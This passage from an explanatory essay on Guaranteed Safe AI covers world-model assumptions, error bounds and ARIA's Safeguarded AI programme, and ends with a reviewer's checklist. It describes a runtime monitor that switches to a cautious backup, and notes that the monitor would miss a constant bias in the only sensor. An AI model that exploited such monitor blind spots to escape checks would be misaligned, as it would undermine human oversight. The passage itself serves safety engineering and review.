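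Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection and give three answers. The first is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million and ten steps a second, this lower bound is 96 per cent for an hour and 42 per cent for a day. But ε has to be estimated from evidence, and the 3/n rule applies to it too.

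Their second answer is that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that the world is predictable enough to model. That is plausible, but engineers can't audit a model buried in a neural network. The third answer, and the best, is that every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The assumptions may still be false, but testers have the list they need to check them.

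*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that a model can be sound without being exact. The statement "the temperature stays below 50 degrees" doesn't predict a precise temperature, but if it is true, a proof can rely on it. The proof in the lane-keeping contract described earlier likewise needs only the perception error to stay below 0.6 m. This bound is much easier to test than the absence of crashes, because every image with a known true position tests it. The essay also recommends a monitor that compares observations with the model and switches to a cautious backup if they disagree. Like any residual test, this monitor would miss a constant bias in the only sensor.

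The largest attempt to put the proposal into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the British research agency ARIA, which Dalrymple directed at first. It originally aimed to use advanced AI, with mathematical guarantees, in areas such as energy networks. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that AI had advanced faster than he expected and many of the capabilities the programme had planned to develop would probably arrive anyway. Ammann's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), says the programme moved £18 million from machine learning to software tools for modelling and proof. It now concentrates first on cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says the agency cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems, though the first-round projects continue.

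The programme's results so far are mostly groundwork. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, including ULTIMATE, that together are meant to define languages for writing world models and proofs. One applied team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. Vilkinsons, whose company HASH leads that work, says in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that HASH's editor for one type of process model also feeds into the programme's tools. As of mid-2026, ARIA has not reported a robot or vehicle in use with a proof that covers its perception. The move to cybersecurity also puts off answering the hardest part of the objection, because engineers can describe a computer program exactly but cannot do the same for a physical setting such as a foggy road.

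### What a reviewer should ask for

- The list of assumptions, with the date of the last review and any change of software, sensors or place of use since then.
- For each assumption, the test that broke it, the smallest and slowest fault that the software noticed, and the harm done by the faults it missed.
- The source of the true state in every test, and the reasons for thinking that it doesn't share the agent's errors.
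- The number of independent trials or hours with the current software, broken down by condition, and how common each condition is in use.
- A record of new kinds of situation met in the field, including those that caused no harm.
- A test of each fallback with the main sensor switched off, and of remote help with the whole fleet asking at once.
- For any proof, the evidence for its world model and the observation that would show the model to be wrong.
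- The results that would make the operator restrict or stop the service, and the name of the person who decides.
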